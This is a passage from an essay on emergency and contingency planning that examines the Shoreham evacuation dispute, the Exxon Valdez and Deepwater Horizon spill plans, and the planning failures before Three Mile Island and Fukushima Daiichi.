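LILCO also argued that Suffolk County and the State of New York would help in a real accident whatever they said beforehand, which both governments disputed. The prediction is plausible, since few officials would stand by during a radiation leak, but it is a poor basis for a plan because officials who have refused to train for a task would have to learn it during the emergency. In November 1987 the NRC changed its rules to specify how it would judge off-site planning where local governments declined to take part.

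The comparison with storms also worked against LILCO. After Hurricane Gloria in 1985, parts of eastern Long Island had no power for up to two weeks, and Long Island Press quotes a critic who said the company's slow response helped doom the plant. The governor, Mario Cuomo, decided that no evacuation plan would work, whether it covered 10, 20 or 50 miles around the reactor. The NRC issued the operating licence in April 1989. *Fission Stories #74* (Lochbaum, 2012) recounts that six weeks earlier LILCO had agreed to hand the plant to a state agency for one dollar, after spending 22 years and more than $5 billion on it.

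Shoreham supports Clarke's claim that planners borrow from familiar events more strongly than it supports Clarke's claim about persuasion. The plan failed to convince the county, the governor or much of the public, and satisfied mainly the federal regulator. The county's refusal to take part also made the plan worse. Roberts argued that the county was resisting any plan at all, which is different from pointing out faults in one. If the county's police had taken part, the plan would have had lawful authority, but the roads could not have carried any more traffic. Since the plant never operated commercially, nobody found out whether the evacuation would have worked.

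### Licences, lawsuits and good records

When a licence depends on a plan, finding that the plan can't work becomes very expensive. A finished $5 billion plant that stands idle costs about $1.1 million a day in interest at 8%. An emergency planner who concluded that the neighbours could not get out in time could leave the company paying that indefinitely. Even an honest planner could feel pressure to choose the more hopeful assumption about traffic.

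Companies also fear losing public trust. In an interview with Grist (2010) after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, Clarke said that there is no effective response to a large oil spill on the open sea, and that a company that admitted this would give somebody a political opportunity. He recalled a man murmuring to him after a conference, "we kind of have to pretend that we can do something about it". This is one remark, recalled by a critic of the industry, so it can't show how common the attitude is.

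Legal risk may discourage companies from writing specific plans. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, observe that victims' lawyers invariably find a "smoking gun" of warnings that the company did not fully acknowledge. A plan that describes exactly how a barrier could fail might later be used in court as such a warning. Having no plan also looks negligent, so a cautious company lawyer might prefer a plan that is vague about how things go wrong.

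Horsley (2017), an intensive-care doctor, describes something similar in his own health organisation. Of its 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines, 28% were out of date, and nearly 19% had been opened fewer than five times, including by their authors. He says that staff often write such documents to satisfy outside agencies, and can present them after an incident to show that a policy existed. Most of these documents were presumably routine procedures. An emergency plan might get more attention, or it might get less because nobody needs it on an ordinary day.

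A barrier's good record can also make its failure hard to take seriously. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and after several earlier flights engineers had found damage to them that the design did not allow for. Each time the shuttle had returned safely, so they judged the damage acceptable and came to treat it as normal when they assessed the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account the engineers were mostly following NASA's procedures, which made it hard for people inside the organisation to notice that their standards had shifted.

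Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned safely before Challenger, but a perfect record of that length is compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 12% per flight. A second O-ring in each booster joint added to the false confidence. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues note in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that decision makers expected the shuttle to survive even if the first O-ring failed. In the accident, the first O-ring's failure led the second to fail. NASA had given the crew no means of escape while the boosters were burning.

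### When the document replaces the work

Organisations may also write such plans because work cannot start without them, even when there has been no disaster and there is hardly any audience. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, call a document that allows work to start an "enabling device". Suppose a contract says that a fuel depot may not fill its new tank until it has an emergency plan. A consultant adapts another depot's plan and leaves in the references to that depot's foam trailer and fire pumps. The project manager checks that the plan has arrived, and filling begins even though the depot has no foam.

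Hutchinson and colleagues describe several ways in which such a document becomes mostly symbolic. It can become speculative, and an assumption looks more real once it is written down. A table row that reads "foam trailer, 10 minutes" looks like a fact. Writing the document also satisfies the need to deal with a problem, even if the problem remains unsolved. Finally, staff start managing the document instead of the hazard. At the depot, a yearly review might correct the telephone numbers and the version number without anyone checking that the trailer is there.

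The paper is theoretical, so it explains how this could happen but does not measure how often it does. It fits a wider distinction between keeping people unharmed and carrying out the activities that organisations label as safety. Provan and Rae (2020) put this distinction to Australian safety inspectors in *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* *Artefacts of risk management*, published in Risk & Regulation, raises the related worry that documents kept to show who was accountable may distract people from managing the risk itself.

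Dekker (2024) lists emergency response planning among safety programmes that yield little. If researchers measure the yield in ordinary workplace injuries, though, the finding is almost no evidence about the value of a plan for a tank explosion, because even a perfect plan for a once-in-a-century accident would not prevent everyday injuries.

### The case for planning anyway

Eriksson and McConnell (2011) argue in *Contingency planning for crisis management* that good planning before a crisis does not guarantee a good response, and that the relationship between the two is more complicated than people often assume. They think contingency planning is valuable, but warn against expecting too much of planners or rushing to vilify them. On this view, a failed response is weak evidence that the plan was a fantasy.

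A plan may be valuable partly because of the meetings it requires. Dant and Francis cite a 1974 study of universities by Cohen and March, who found that plans serve as symbols, games, advertisements and excuses for interaction. An essay in the Managing Research Library attributes much of the power of planning to bringing people into contact and to what they tell each other about current conditions. A depot manager who has spent two afternoons with the local fire chief knows whom to ring and what the fire engines can carry, even if the scenario they discussed never occurs.

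New York City's experience on 11 September 2001 supports this. The city lost its emergency operations centre, which was in a building next to the twin towers. Within days, staff were running a new one on a Hudson River pier where the city had been about to hold an exercise for a different kind of emergency. Any plan that depended on the original building was useless by that afternoon, but the staff and their working relationships remained.

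The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more general case against detailed prediction in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting a danger and guarding against it, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers after they appear. Anticipation works well for dangers that people understand. When they don't know what is coming, money spent guarding against the wrong danger is wasted, while skilled staff, spare equipment and savings can help with almost any danger. Clarke's fantasy documents are attempts at anticipation in the situations where Wildavsky thought it worked worst.

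Resilience is limited in the worst accidents, however, because people develop it partly through trial and error, and a town can't go through several meltdowns to learn how to evacuate. Staff also can't improvise a few tonnes of firefighting foam in half an hour. Someone has to predict the fire well enough to buy the foam, even if the rest of the response is left to judgement. In *A plan for (certain) failure*, Brown and Eriksson (2008) accept that plans serve to reassure organisations and the public, but propose more realistic ones that still offer guidance when the organisation itself has partly failed.

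### Normal accidents and high reliability

An older dispute is about whether planning can work at all for the most dangerous technologies. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The theory uses two properties of a system. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that staff did not expect and may not see. The other is tight coupling, which means that trouble spreads quickly because there is little slack between the parts. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* gives an assembly line as an example of a simpler, linear system.

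Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. Contingency plans are hard to use in such an accident, because staff must work out what has happened before they can find the right page, and they lack the understanding and the time to do so. Perrow had also taken a side over Shoreham. *Charles Perrow CV* lists his consulting and testimony in 1986 to help Suffolk County oppose the plant.

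High-reliability researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations run hazardous operations for years with very few accidents. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and found technical skill, close attention to small problems and a habit of learning. They also thought front-line workers who know the technology may have to invent new actions in a crisis, or work around a foolish rule. They saw plans as useful mainly as practice for people who may have to depart from them.

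Leveson and colleagues object to both theories. Perrow rated whole industries as complex or tightly coupled, and the ratings predict accidents poorly. He put nuclear weapons in his most dangerous category, yet none had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. Refineries and chemical plants often have accidents, although he put them in a safer category. Perrow admitted that he might have based the ratings partly on a rough idea of how often accidents happened, which would make the theory circular.

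Dulac and colleagues argue that the high-reliability studies picked systems that were easy to keep safe. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart so that there is time to correct a mistake, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone its flights in bad weather. They add that Roberts's definition is too generous, because it counts an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Almost any hazardous organisation still in business would qualify. They also quote La Porte and Consolini saying that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about their work. The space shuttle, by contrast, had about 4,000 critical components and over 3,000 waivers for them, which allowed it to fly with unresolved problems.

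Leveson and colleagues hold that engineers can often choose the amount of slack, and that this choice affects whether a plan is workable. In the earlier petrol tank example, the slow plan took 37 minutes to close the valve, but the tank overflowed after six. If the depot set its normal filling limit lower, so that 400 cubic metres of space remained when the switch should have acted, the same plan would close the valve before any petrol spilled. The depot would lose some storage, as slack usually requires giving up some capacity.

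### Telling a symbolic plan from an honest one

An honest plan can fail badly when events go beyond what planners could reasonably expect, so failure alone is weak evidence that a plan was symbolic. Suppose half of all plans for extreme accidents are symbolic, and that 95% of symbolic plans and 80% of honest ones fail in a real accident. Learning that a plan failed then raises the chance that it was symbolic from 50% to only 54%.

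Evidence from before the accident can be much stronger. Suppose that 60% of organisations with symbolic plans never bought the main equipment on their lists, compared with 10% of those with honest plans. An inspector who finds that the equipment was never bought can put the chance that the plan is symbolic at 86%. These numbers are also invented, but several observations should distinguish the two kinds of plan in this way.

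| What to check | Expected with an honest plan | Expected with a symbolic plan |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and staff on the list | The organisation has paid for them | They exist only in the text |
| Limits | The authors state what size of accident would overwhelm the response | The authors claim to cover every size |
| After a failed drill | Managers change the plan or the budget | Managers change the wording or the pass mark |
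| The assumption that failed in the accident | Nobody had good reason to doubt it | Someone had already told the authors it was false |

The Shoreham plan gives mixed results on these checks. LILCO spent money to assign real staff and trucks, which suggests that at least some of its managers meant the plan seriously. But it also kept relying on functions that a court had ruled illegal for it to perform. Plans probably range from honest to symbolic, and one plan can have an honest chapter on first aid and a symbolic one on evacuation.

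Clarke's thesis can be read as saying that organisations write fantasy documents when they have no experience of the event and no proven way to respond. This version can be tested only if the tester decides beforehand which events count as unfamiliar. Otherwise a defender could explain away any plan that worked by saying the event must have been familiar enough. Perrow admitted the same circularity in his own ratings. The broader version, that every plan for a disaster is a fantasy, is false, and Clarke doesn't believe it. Guillén notes that Clarke's book describes several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm, and in the Grist interview Clarke said that the chemical industry generally plans fairly well and that airlines must be first rate.

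Clarke's dozen or so cases show that such plans exist and how organisations come to write them, but not what share of all plans they make up, because he went looking for examples. Successful preparation is also easy to miss. *Preparing for the Future* (2000) calls the preparation for the millennium computer bug an unexpected success, but when most computers kept working on 1 January 2000, it was hard to tell how much was due to the repairs and how much to the danger having been exaggerated. The clearest evidence against Clarke would be a group of organisations that wrote plans for events nobody had experienced, bought what the plans required, and then coped when the events came.

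## Accident inquiries: two oil spills

The tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska in March 1989, and the Macondo well blew out under the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. Each accident caused a very large oil spill, and in each case regulators had approved the oil companies' spill plans within the previous two years. Public commissions investigated both accidents, so outsiders can compare what the companies had promised with what their crews managed to do.

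### What Alyeska planned for

Alyeska, owned by seven oil companies, ran the tanker terminal at Valdez and was the first to respond to spills in Prince William Sound. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990), which the state legislature created after the accident, traced the company's plans back to 1976. During a review in 1986, Alyeska gave state officials a scenario for a 200,000-barrel spill but said one that large was "highly unlikely", partly because most of the tankers were American-registered and had licensed masters or pilots.

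Alyeska also estimated that a spill of that size would happen once in 241 years, and that the most likely spill from a tanker was 1,000 to 2,000 barrels. If the 241-year estimate was right, the chance of at least one such spill in 30 years of operation was about 12%, which is hard to call highly unlikely. Tankers had carried oil through the sound more than 8,700 times in 12 years without a major disaster, but that record didn't justify much more confidence. It is compatible with a risk as high as one in 2,900 per passage, which would mean a disaster every four years at the same level of traffic.

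On the night of the accident, the pilot left the Exxon Valdez at 11:24 p.m., as pilots normally did once a ship was through the narrows. The captain, a licensed master, then went to his cabin and left the third mate as the only officer on the bridge. The mate may have been awake and mostly at work for up to 18 hours. The Coast Guard's traffic centre did not notice that the ship had left the shipping lanes. At 12:04 a.m. the ship struck Bligh Reef, spilling 10.8 million gallons of crude oil.

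### The barge and the first three days

Alyeska had promised to get a barge with clean-up equipment to a spill within five hours. The barge carried floating barriers, called booms, to hold oil in place and skimmers to lift it off the water. The barge arrived 14 hours and 24 minutes after Alyeska heard of the grounding.

Crews had unloaded the barge after a smaller spill in January. A winter storm had damaged its bow, though it could still float. Several feet of snow covered much of the equipment in the yard, and only one crew member was qualified to drive the forklift and operate the crane, so he went back and forth between them. Alyeska's staff then switched the cranes to loading pumping equipment, because they understood the Coast Guard's messages as an instruction to load it first. The Coast Guard feared that the tanker would capsize with some 42 million gallons still on board. Its commander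 in Valdez later said that he had never imagined the barge was unloaded.

The five-hour promise assumed daylight, summer weather and a loaded barge, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1990). Dan Lawn, a state inspector in Valdez, wrote in December 1984 that the barge was ready in summer but Alyeska stored all its equipment in winter. In 1986 one of his colleagues suggested an unannounced drill at ten o'clock on a January night. The drill Alyeska had to pass that year took place in November, after extensive preparations, with floating oranges in place of oil. A state official judged the result acceptable, though "not by a wide margin".

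The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the ten hours lost to the late barge had no material effect because the spill was so large. By Sunday afternoon, about 61 hours after the grounding, crews had collected 2,000 barrels, an average of 33 an hour. They would have needed to collect more than 4,000 an hour to recover all the oil by then. At their actual rate, another ten hours would have removed about 0.1% of it. On the first evening, they had to stop skimming after collecting 210 barrels because they had nowhere to put more oil.

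The weather was also unusually good for a cleanup. The sea stayed calm for almost three days, and most of the oil stayed off the beaches. On Sunday night a storm with winds of 73 miles an hour drove it ashore. By then the responders had recovered, burned or dispersed about 1.5% of the oil. The State of Alaska had taken the plan to mean that Alyeska could recover an entire spill of 240,000 barrels in 72 hours, according to a state chart that the Alaska Oil Spill Commission reprinted.

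The companies also wanted to spray dispersants, chemicals that break oil into droplets that mix into the water. Alyeska asked permission to apply 50,000 gallons but had less than 4,000 at the terminal and no aircraft equipped to spray it. Treating the whole spill would have taken 540,000 gallons, and the stocks at Valdez, Kenai and Anchorage together held about 4% of that. Officials spent much of the weekend arguing over whether to allow the spraying. Nobody had settled in advance when dispersants would work, so the first test took place on calm water, where they don't mix with the oil.

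It was also unclear who had authority over the response. Under Alyeska's plan, the company would keep control of a response unless a government agency took over. But Exxon had told the state in 1982 that it would probably manage any major spill from its own ships, and it took charge at noon on the second day. The two companies had no written procedure for the handover. The National Response Team's *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (1989), a report to the president by the federal agencies responsible for spills, found that the various plans did not refer to each other or set up a workable chain of command.

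Parts of the response went well. Exxon brought in a second tanker and pumped out most of the oil left on the Exxon Valdez, so about 80% of the cargo never reached the sea. Fishermen from Cordova and Valdez used booms and their own boats to keep the slick away from three salmon hatcheries. They had been offering help since the first morning, but nobody met them to make a plan until Monday night. By 5 April the boom around one hatchery alone was 66,000 feet long. In 1977 state reviewers had asked Alyeska to keep about 60,000 feet of boom at the terminal and another 80,000 around the sound, but the company had refused to buy more than 11,000.

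Even a well-prepared and well-executed plan probably could not have kept the oil from reaching shore, though the Alaska Oil Spill Commission believed it might have. The commission itself found that clean-up is an ineffective way to keep oil off beaches, even in good conditions. More boom would probably have protected more bays and hatcheries, but recovering most of the oil would have taken a skimming fleet more than 100 times as productive as the one that worked that weekend.

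### The Macondo blowout preventer

In the Gulf, the barrier that failed was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams. On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had hired from the drilling company Transocean, was preparing to leave the Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana in 5,000 feet of water. The crew misread a pressure test that indicated the cement at the bottom of the well was not holding, and they noticed the inflow of oil and gas very late. The gas exploded, killing 11 workers, and the rig sank two days later. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed, blamed a series of mistakes and "an overall failure of management".

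The crew tried to close the preventer from the rig. An automatic system in each of the preventer's two control pods was also supposed to close the blind shear ram if an accident cut the connections to the rig. Investigators later raised the preventer from the seabed. Det Norske Veritas, which examined it for the government, found that the drill pipe had buckled and lay partly outside the reach of the ram's blades.

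The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, gave a slightly different account in 2014. It thought that the ram had probably closed on the first night but had punctured the buckled pipe instead of sealing the well. It also found the same kind of wiring mistake in both pods, which were duplicates. In the blue pod, the mistake had drained the battery, so the pod could not work. The yellow pod probably worked only by luck, because a second dead battery disabled a part that the faulty wiring would otherwise have made work against the rest. Routine tests had revealed none of these faults.

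### BP's plans

BP's planners wrote very little about what they would do if the preventer did not close. In the exploration plan for the well, filed in early 2009, BP estimated the worst possible discharge at 162,000 barrels a day. It considered a damaging spill unlikely, citing the distance to shore and the equipment available to respond. BP did not include a blowout scenario and wrote that none was required. This was correct, because the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, had issued a notice in 2008 that limited the requirement to certain kinds of well, and Macondo was not one of them.

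For the clean-up, BP relied on a plan of nearly 600 pages for its operations throughout the Gulf of Mexico. The plan listed seals and walruses as species of concern, according to Scientific American's *Safety First*. No walruses live in the Gulf, and the plan's writers had apparently copied text about wildlife from federal websites without checking whether it applied. The plan also named as a wildlife adviser a scientist who had died several years earlier.

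The plan's mention of walruses became famous because it showed that nobody had read the plan carefully, but it didn't make oil any harder to collect. The recovery figures were a more serious fault. BP claimed it had access to enough equipment to recover about 490,000 barrels a day, almost twice the 250,000 in its largest spill scenario. Under federal rules, companies calculated this capacity as 20% of what a skimmer could pump in 24 hours. The formula leaves out the time a boat takes to find thick oil on the open sea, where a slick soon spreads into a thin film.

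The Macondo well released roughly 60,000 barrels a day at first, far less than either of BP's worst-case scenarios. Federal scientists estimated that skimmers recovered about 3% of the oil. The government put the total spill at 4.9 million barrels, so skimmers recovered about 150,000 barrels over the whole response, less than a third of what BP had claimed it could recover in a single day.

### Eighty-seven days

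Skimming dealt only with oil that had already escaped. Responders also had to stop the flow from the well, which took 87 days.

| Attempt | Dates in 2010 | Prepared before the accident? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater robots try to close the preventer | Late April to 5 May | Yes, the preventer had connections for robots | Failed |
| Relief wells drilled to reach Macondo far below the seabed | From 2 May | Yes, as an established method | Reached the well in September |
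| Steel dome lowered over the main leak | 7 May | Partly, such domes existed for shallow water | Ice-like crystals blocked it |
| Tube pushed into the broken pipe | 16 to 25 May | No | Collected about 22,000 barrels in all |
| Heavy mud and debris pumped into the preventer | 26 to 28 May | Partly, but nobody had tried it at this depth | Failed |
| Loose cap over the cut pipe, with a line to a ship | From 3 June | No | Collected up to about 15,000 barrels a day |
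| Capping stack, a smaller set of rams bolted on top | 12 to 15 July | No, engineers assembled it during the response | Stopped the flow |

BP had prepared only two ways to stop the flow. It could close the preventer, the barrier that had just failed, or drill a relief well, which was reliable but took months. The robots lost several days trying to close the preventer because a connection that engineers thought led to one of its working rams led instead to a ram used only for tests. Nobody had prepared a way to measure the flow either, and for about a month the official estimate was 5,000 barrels a day, roughly a twelfth of the later figure. An engineer who believed that estimate would have been far too optimistic about stopping the flow by pumping in mud.

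BP and its contractors improvised impressively. Within weeks they were building equipment that had never existed for that depth, with government scientists checking their work, and the capping stack succeeded. But improvising was slow, and the well was releasing as much oil as the whole Exxon Valdez spill about every five days. If a company had kept a capping stack ready and closed the well on day 21, about three-quarters of the oil that spilled would have stayed in the ground, assuming a roughly steady flow.

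That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic. After the attempt with heavy mud failed, engineers worried that the well's steel lining was damaged and that closing the top could therefore force oil out through the surrounding seabed. Officials allowed BP to close the stack in July only as a test, while scientists watched the pressure. Even if a stack had been ready on day 21, the same checks might have delayed its use. Companies drilling in the Gulf now have to show that they can get capping equipment.

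### The two plans on the five tests

| Test | Alyeska's plan for Prince William Sound | BP's plans for Macondo |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from the barrier having failed | Partly. It had a scenario for 200,000 barrels, but equipment for a much smaller spill | No for the well, since it had no blowout scenario. Yes for oil already on the water |
| People and equipment survive the cause | Yes. The grounding did no harm to the terminal | Partly. The explosion destroyed the rig but left the boats and crews ashore unharmed |
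| Acts before the harm is done | No. Crews had collected about 1% of the oil when the storm came | No. Closing the well took 87 days |
| Named person with authority at a stated trigger | No. The handover was unwritten, and officials argued over dispersants | Partly. The law settled who paid and who supervised, but no plan set triggers for each attempt on the well |
| Tried under realistic conditions | No. Drills were small or well prepared, and used no winter night | No. Nobody had tried to cap a flowing well at that depth |

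Alyeska's plan clearly fails three of the five tests, so it was a formal plan. BP's plans as a whole clearly fail only two. Judged only on closing the well, they also fail the first test because they had no blowout scenario, so for that task they were formal too. The scores are rough, and Alyeska's score on the second test is lenient. Winter weather, not the reef, damaged its barge, but tankers sail in winter too.

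Both plans only partly fit Clarke's term "fantasy document", because both companies had real resources. Alyeska owned skimmers and used them competently on small spills, and BP had contracts for a large fleet of boats. But the plans assumed that equipment that worked on one kind of spill would also work on another. Alyeska had less excuse, because state reviewers had told it for 12 years that its equipment was inadequate. A terminal manager also warned in a 1984 letter that the company could probably not clean up even a medium-sized spill, and he lost his job within hours of delivering it.

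### The defence

The companies replied that they had done what the rules required. George Nelson, Alyeska's president at the time of the spill, told the Alaskan commission that the plan was a good one for the most likely spill, of 1,000 to 2,000 barrels. Another Alyeska executive complained that people judged the plan by whether it could pick up a quarter of a million barrels before the oil reached the shore. In a statement now in the files of the Alaska House Resources Committee, Alyeska insisted that the government's approvals had been serious and said it had told reviewers that oil would reach the shore even from a spill of about 4,000 barrels. MarineLink later reported that the company had to be ready for a spill of roughly that size in 1989.

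State officials partly agreed. Paul O'Brien, who led the state's review, confirmed that Alaskan law called for a plan for the most likely case, but he had expected Alyeska to be able to scale up its response. The state was also in a weak position. Its main penalty was to withdraw approval, which could have shut a pipeline that carried a quarter of the oil produced in the United States. Bill Ross, who headed the state's environment department during the review in 1986, said that he had never thought about shutting it down. The oil companies had helped create this weakness by suing successfully in the 1970s to overturn much of Alaska's tanker law.

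BP has a stronger legal defence. In 2015 a federal judge, Carl Barbier, found that the company had not been grossly negligent in preparing to stop a blowout, because the rules did not require a ready-made capping stack and other companies had none. He had already found BP grossly negligent in causing the accident. The National Commission also held that the errors were not limited to one company, according to ARCUS's summary of its report, and that neither industry nor government was prepared to contain a deepwater blowout. Several of BP's competitors also included walruses in their plans for the Gulf. At a congressional hearing in June 2010, the head of ExxonMobil said that the industry was not well equipped to deal with such spills, which was why it put so much effort into preventing them.

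This defence answers the charge that the companies broke the planning rules, but it doesn't make the plans any better, and it shifts much of the blame to the rules. Regulators in both places let companies prepare for the most likely spill. An American environmental review of drilling in the Gulf had estimated that the most likely large spill would be 4,600 barrels, close to Alaska's figure. Small spills are much more common than large ones, so the most likely size will almost always be small. A company that prepares for that size can have a good record for years and still be unable to respond to the accident that would do most of the damage.

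Sizing equipment for the most likely spill can still be reasonable if large spills are rare and more equipment would barely help. Alyeska could have argued, probably correctly, that no fleet would recover 257,000 barrels from the sea, but it should then have said so in its plan. With that warning, fishing towns could have decided whether to buy booms for the hatcheries, and the state could have spent the money on tugs to escort the tankers. The mayor of Homer, a town the oil threatened, told the commission that after the accident an Alyeska engineer had admitted, under pressure, that the company had always known it could not protect the beaches.

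### What an inquiry can't show

Investigators know the outcome and can search years of paperwork for warnings. The Alaskan commission found many, but its history also contains praise. A Coast Guard admiral thought the first plan "quite good", and a state official who watched a drill in 1980 admired how professionally the crew ran it. If the tanker had missed the reef, the angry memos might look like ordinary quarrels between a regulator and a large company. Lawn's note about the winter storage is better evidence than most of the memos, because he wrote it more than four years before the spill and named one of the faults that delayed the barge.

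Commissioners can also have a stake in what they investigate. Walter Parker, who chaired the Alaskan commission, had led the state task force that proposed strict tanker rules in the 1970s, and he wrote in the foreword that following the original rules would have prevented the disaster. He may well have been right, but he was judging the abandonment of rules he had helped propose. The National Commission also concluded that the loss of the Macondo well could have been prevented, the first of the seven conclusions reproduced in Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*. After almost any accident, an investigator can find some step that would have prevented it, but that doesn't mean people could have known beforehand which of many steps mattered.

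Alaska had more than 400 oil spill plans on file when the Alaska Oil Spill Commission reported, and Alyeska's was the largest and most elaborate. Nobody convened a commission to study the plans that companies never had to use or the spills that crews contained quickly, so the two cases can't show what share of such plans would fail. Regulators had approved both plans, though, which shows that approval is weak evidence that a plan will work.

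## Accident inquiries: two reactors and a fuel depot

Regulators sometimes approve weak plans, or ask for none, because they trust the barriers as much as the companies do. Official inquiries found that such trust had influenced planning before three other accidents: the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005, and the three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. People at all three sites improvised much of the response, and their success depended largely on how much time and working equipment they still had.

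### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but did not close, so cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and residents received very little radiation.

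*The Need For Change* (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979) criticised regulators and the industry for concentrating on the worst equipment failures. They had studied cases such as the break of a huge cooling pipe in great detail, and reasoned that if a plant could survive that, smaller faults were less of a worry. But a huge break develops so fast that automatic equipment has to respond, while a small leak develops slowly and its outcome depends on operators who understand what they are seeing. In planning for failures inside the plant, the nuclear industry had made nearly the opposite mistake to Alyeska, which had prepared for small spills and neglected the large one.

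After a similar incident at another plant, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor system at Three Mile Island, warned that operators could wrongly turn off the emergency cooling. He urged the company to send out clear instructions, but no new instructions had gone out when the accident happened 13 months later. In the first few minutes of the accident, more than 100 alarms went off, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

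Planning outside the plant was even weaker. The commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that emergency planning had a low priority at the NRC and at its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. It attributed this to the regulators' confidence in the safeguards designed into reactors and to their wish to avoid raising public concern about nuclear power. The second reason is the opposite of what Clarke's argument would predict, because in Clarke's account organisations reassured the public by producing elaborate plans.

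The NRC required Three Mile Island's owner to plan for evacuation only within a "low population zone". The owner set the size of this zone by assuming a very serious accident and calculating where a person would receive at least 25 rem of radiation, an extremely large dose. The result was a circle with a radius of two miles. By the same calculation, someone living just outside the circle could receive nearly as much radiation, but the NRC required no plan for that person. A Pennsylvania rule called for plans out to five miles, but none of the communities within that distance had an emergency plan, and the county plans contained no detailed evacuation plans.

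On the third day, a Friday, NRC staff misinterpreted a burst of radiation and recommended an evacuation. Governor Dick Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Over the weekend, some NRC officials wrongly believed that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might soon explode, and planners hurriedly drew up evacuation plans for 10 and then 20 miles. A 20-mile zone covers 100 times the area of the NRC's original zone and 16 times the area of Pennsylvania's.

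There were no hospitals within five miles of the plant, but there were several in the wider zones. The NRC thought it could give a few hours' warning, but hospital administrators said they would need substantially longer. There was also not enough potassium iodide, a drug that protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine, for the people within 20 miles. The government and private companies got large supplies to Pennsylvania within two days. This was quick for an improvised effort but far too slow for a drug that works best when people take it before exposure or within a few hours of it.

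The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island called it "one of the many ironies of this event" that local authorities did their most relevant planning during the accident. Because so little radiation escaped, nobody learned whether those plans would have worked. The planners had several days to write them, which they would not have had if the containment had failed on the first morning.

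### A power cut that was supposed to be short

A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so pumps must keep it cool, and most of these pumps need electricity. Engineers call it a station blackout when a plant loses both the grid and its emergency generators. Okamoto (2021), in *Discussion on Station Blackout*, distinguishes this from a complete blackout, in which the plant loses all electric power, including its batteries.

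In 1990, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission adopted a design guideline that did not require designers to consider a long station blackout, reasoning that staff could be expected to repair the power lines or the generators in time. Two years earlier, the American NRC had required plants to show that they could cope with a blackout, typically for four or eight hours. A working group of the Japanese commission discussed changing the guideline in the early 1990s. The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012) reports that the group's report included a text written by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, and that no countermeasures followed.

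The guideline was reasonable for the power cuts Japan had experienced, since its grid was reliable and its repair crews were good. But it assumed that whatever cut the power would not also disable the roads, switchboards or crews.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid, and the emergency generators started. About 50 minutes later a tsunami came over the seawall. *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation* (Suzuki, 2026) describes how it flooded the underground switchboard and the emergency generators. Two newer generators were undamaged, but nobody could use them because their switchboards had flooded. A third surviving generator still had a working switchboard and kept two of the six reactors safe. At the others, grid power did not return for about nine days, so even a plant that met the American rule would have run out of time.

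### Working without instruments

TEPCO's accident procedures relied on control-room staff being able to read their instruments and operate valves from their desks. Both tasks depended on batteries, which the flood had disabled at three of the reactors. The US National Academies concluded that the loss of power left staff without current information about the reactors and greatly narrowed their options.

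The first reactor to melt down, Unit 1, had a cooling system that could work without pumps. When its control circuit lost battery power, it closed the system's valves, because the designers had meant it to isolate a broken pipe. For hours, managers in the emergency office believed the system was still cooling the reactor. Workers carried batteries, some taken from cars, into the dark control room and got a water gauge working that evening. It showed water above the fuel, although later analysis suggests the fuel had already started to melt. Staff had to read the severe accident manual by torchlight, and NAIIC (2012), the independent commission that Japan's parliament appointed, found that parts of its diagrams were missing.

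Soon after five o'clock on the first afternoon, the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, asked his staff to look into pumping water into the reactors with fire engines. The accident plan did not assign this job to any team, and for hours nobody took it on. The first water from a fire engine reached Unit 1 at about four the next morning, some 12 hours after the tsunami. TEPCO also sent generator trucks, which got stuck in traffic. Workers connected one on the afternoon of 12 March, but minutes later a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 damaged the cable.

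At Unit 3 the staff had more time but still lost cooling. *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, a chapter of the final report by the Japanese government's investigation committee, criticises them for shutting down a working emergency pump by hand before another way to inject water was ready. The reactor then went without water for nearly seven hours.

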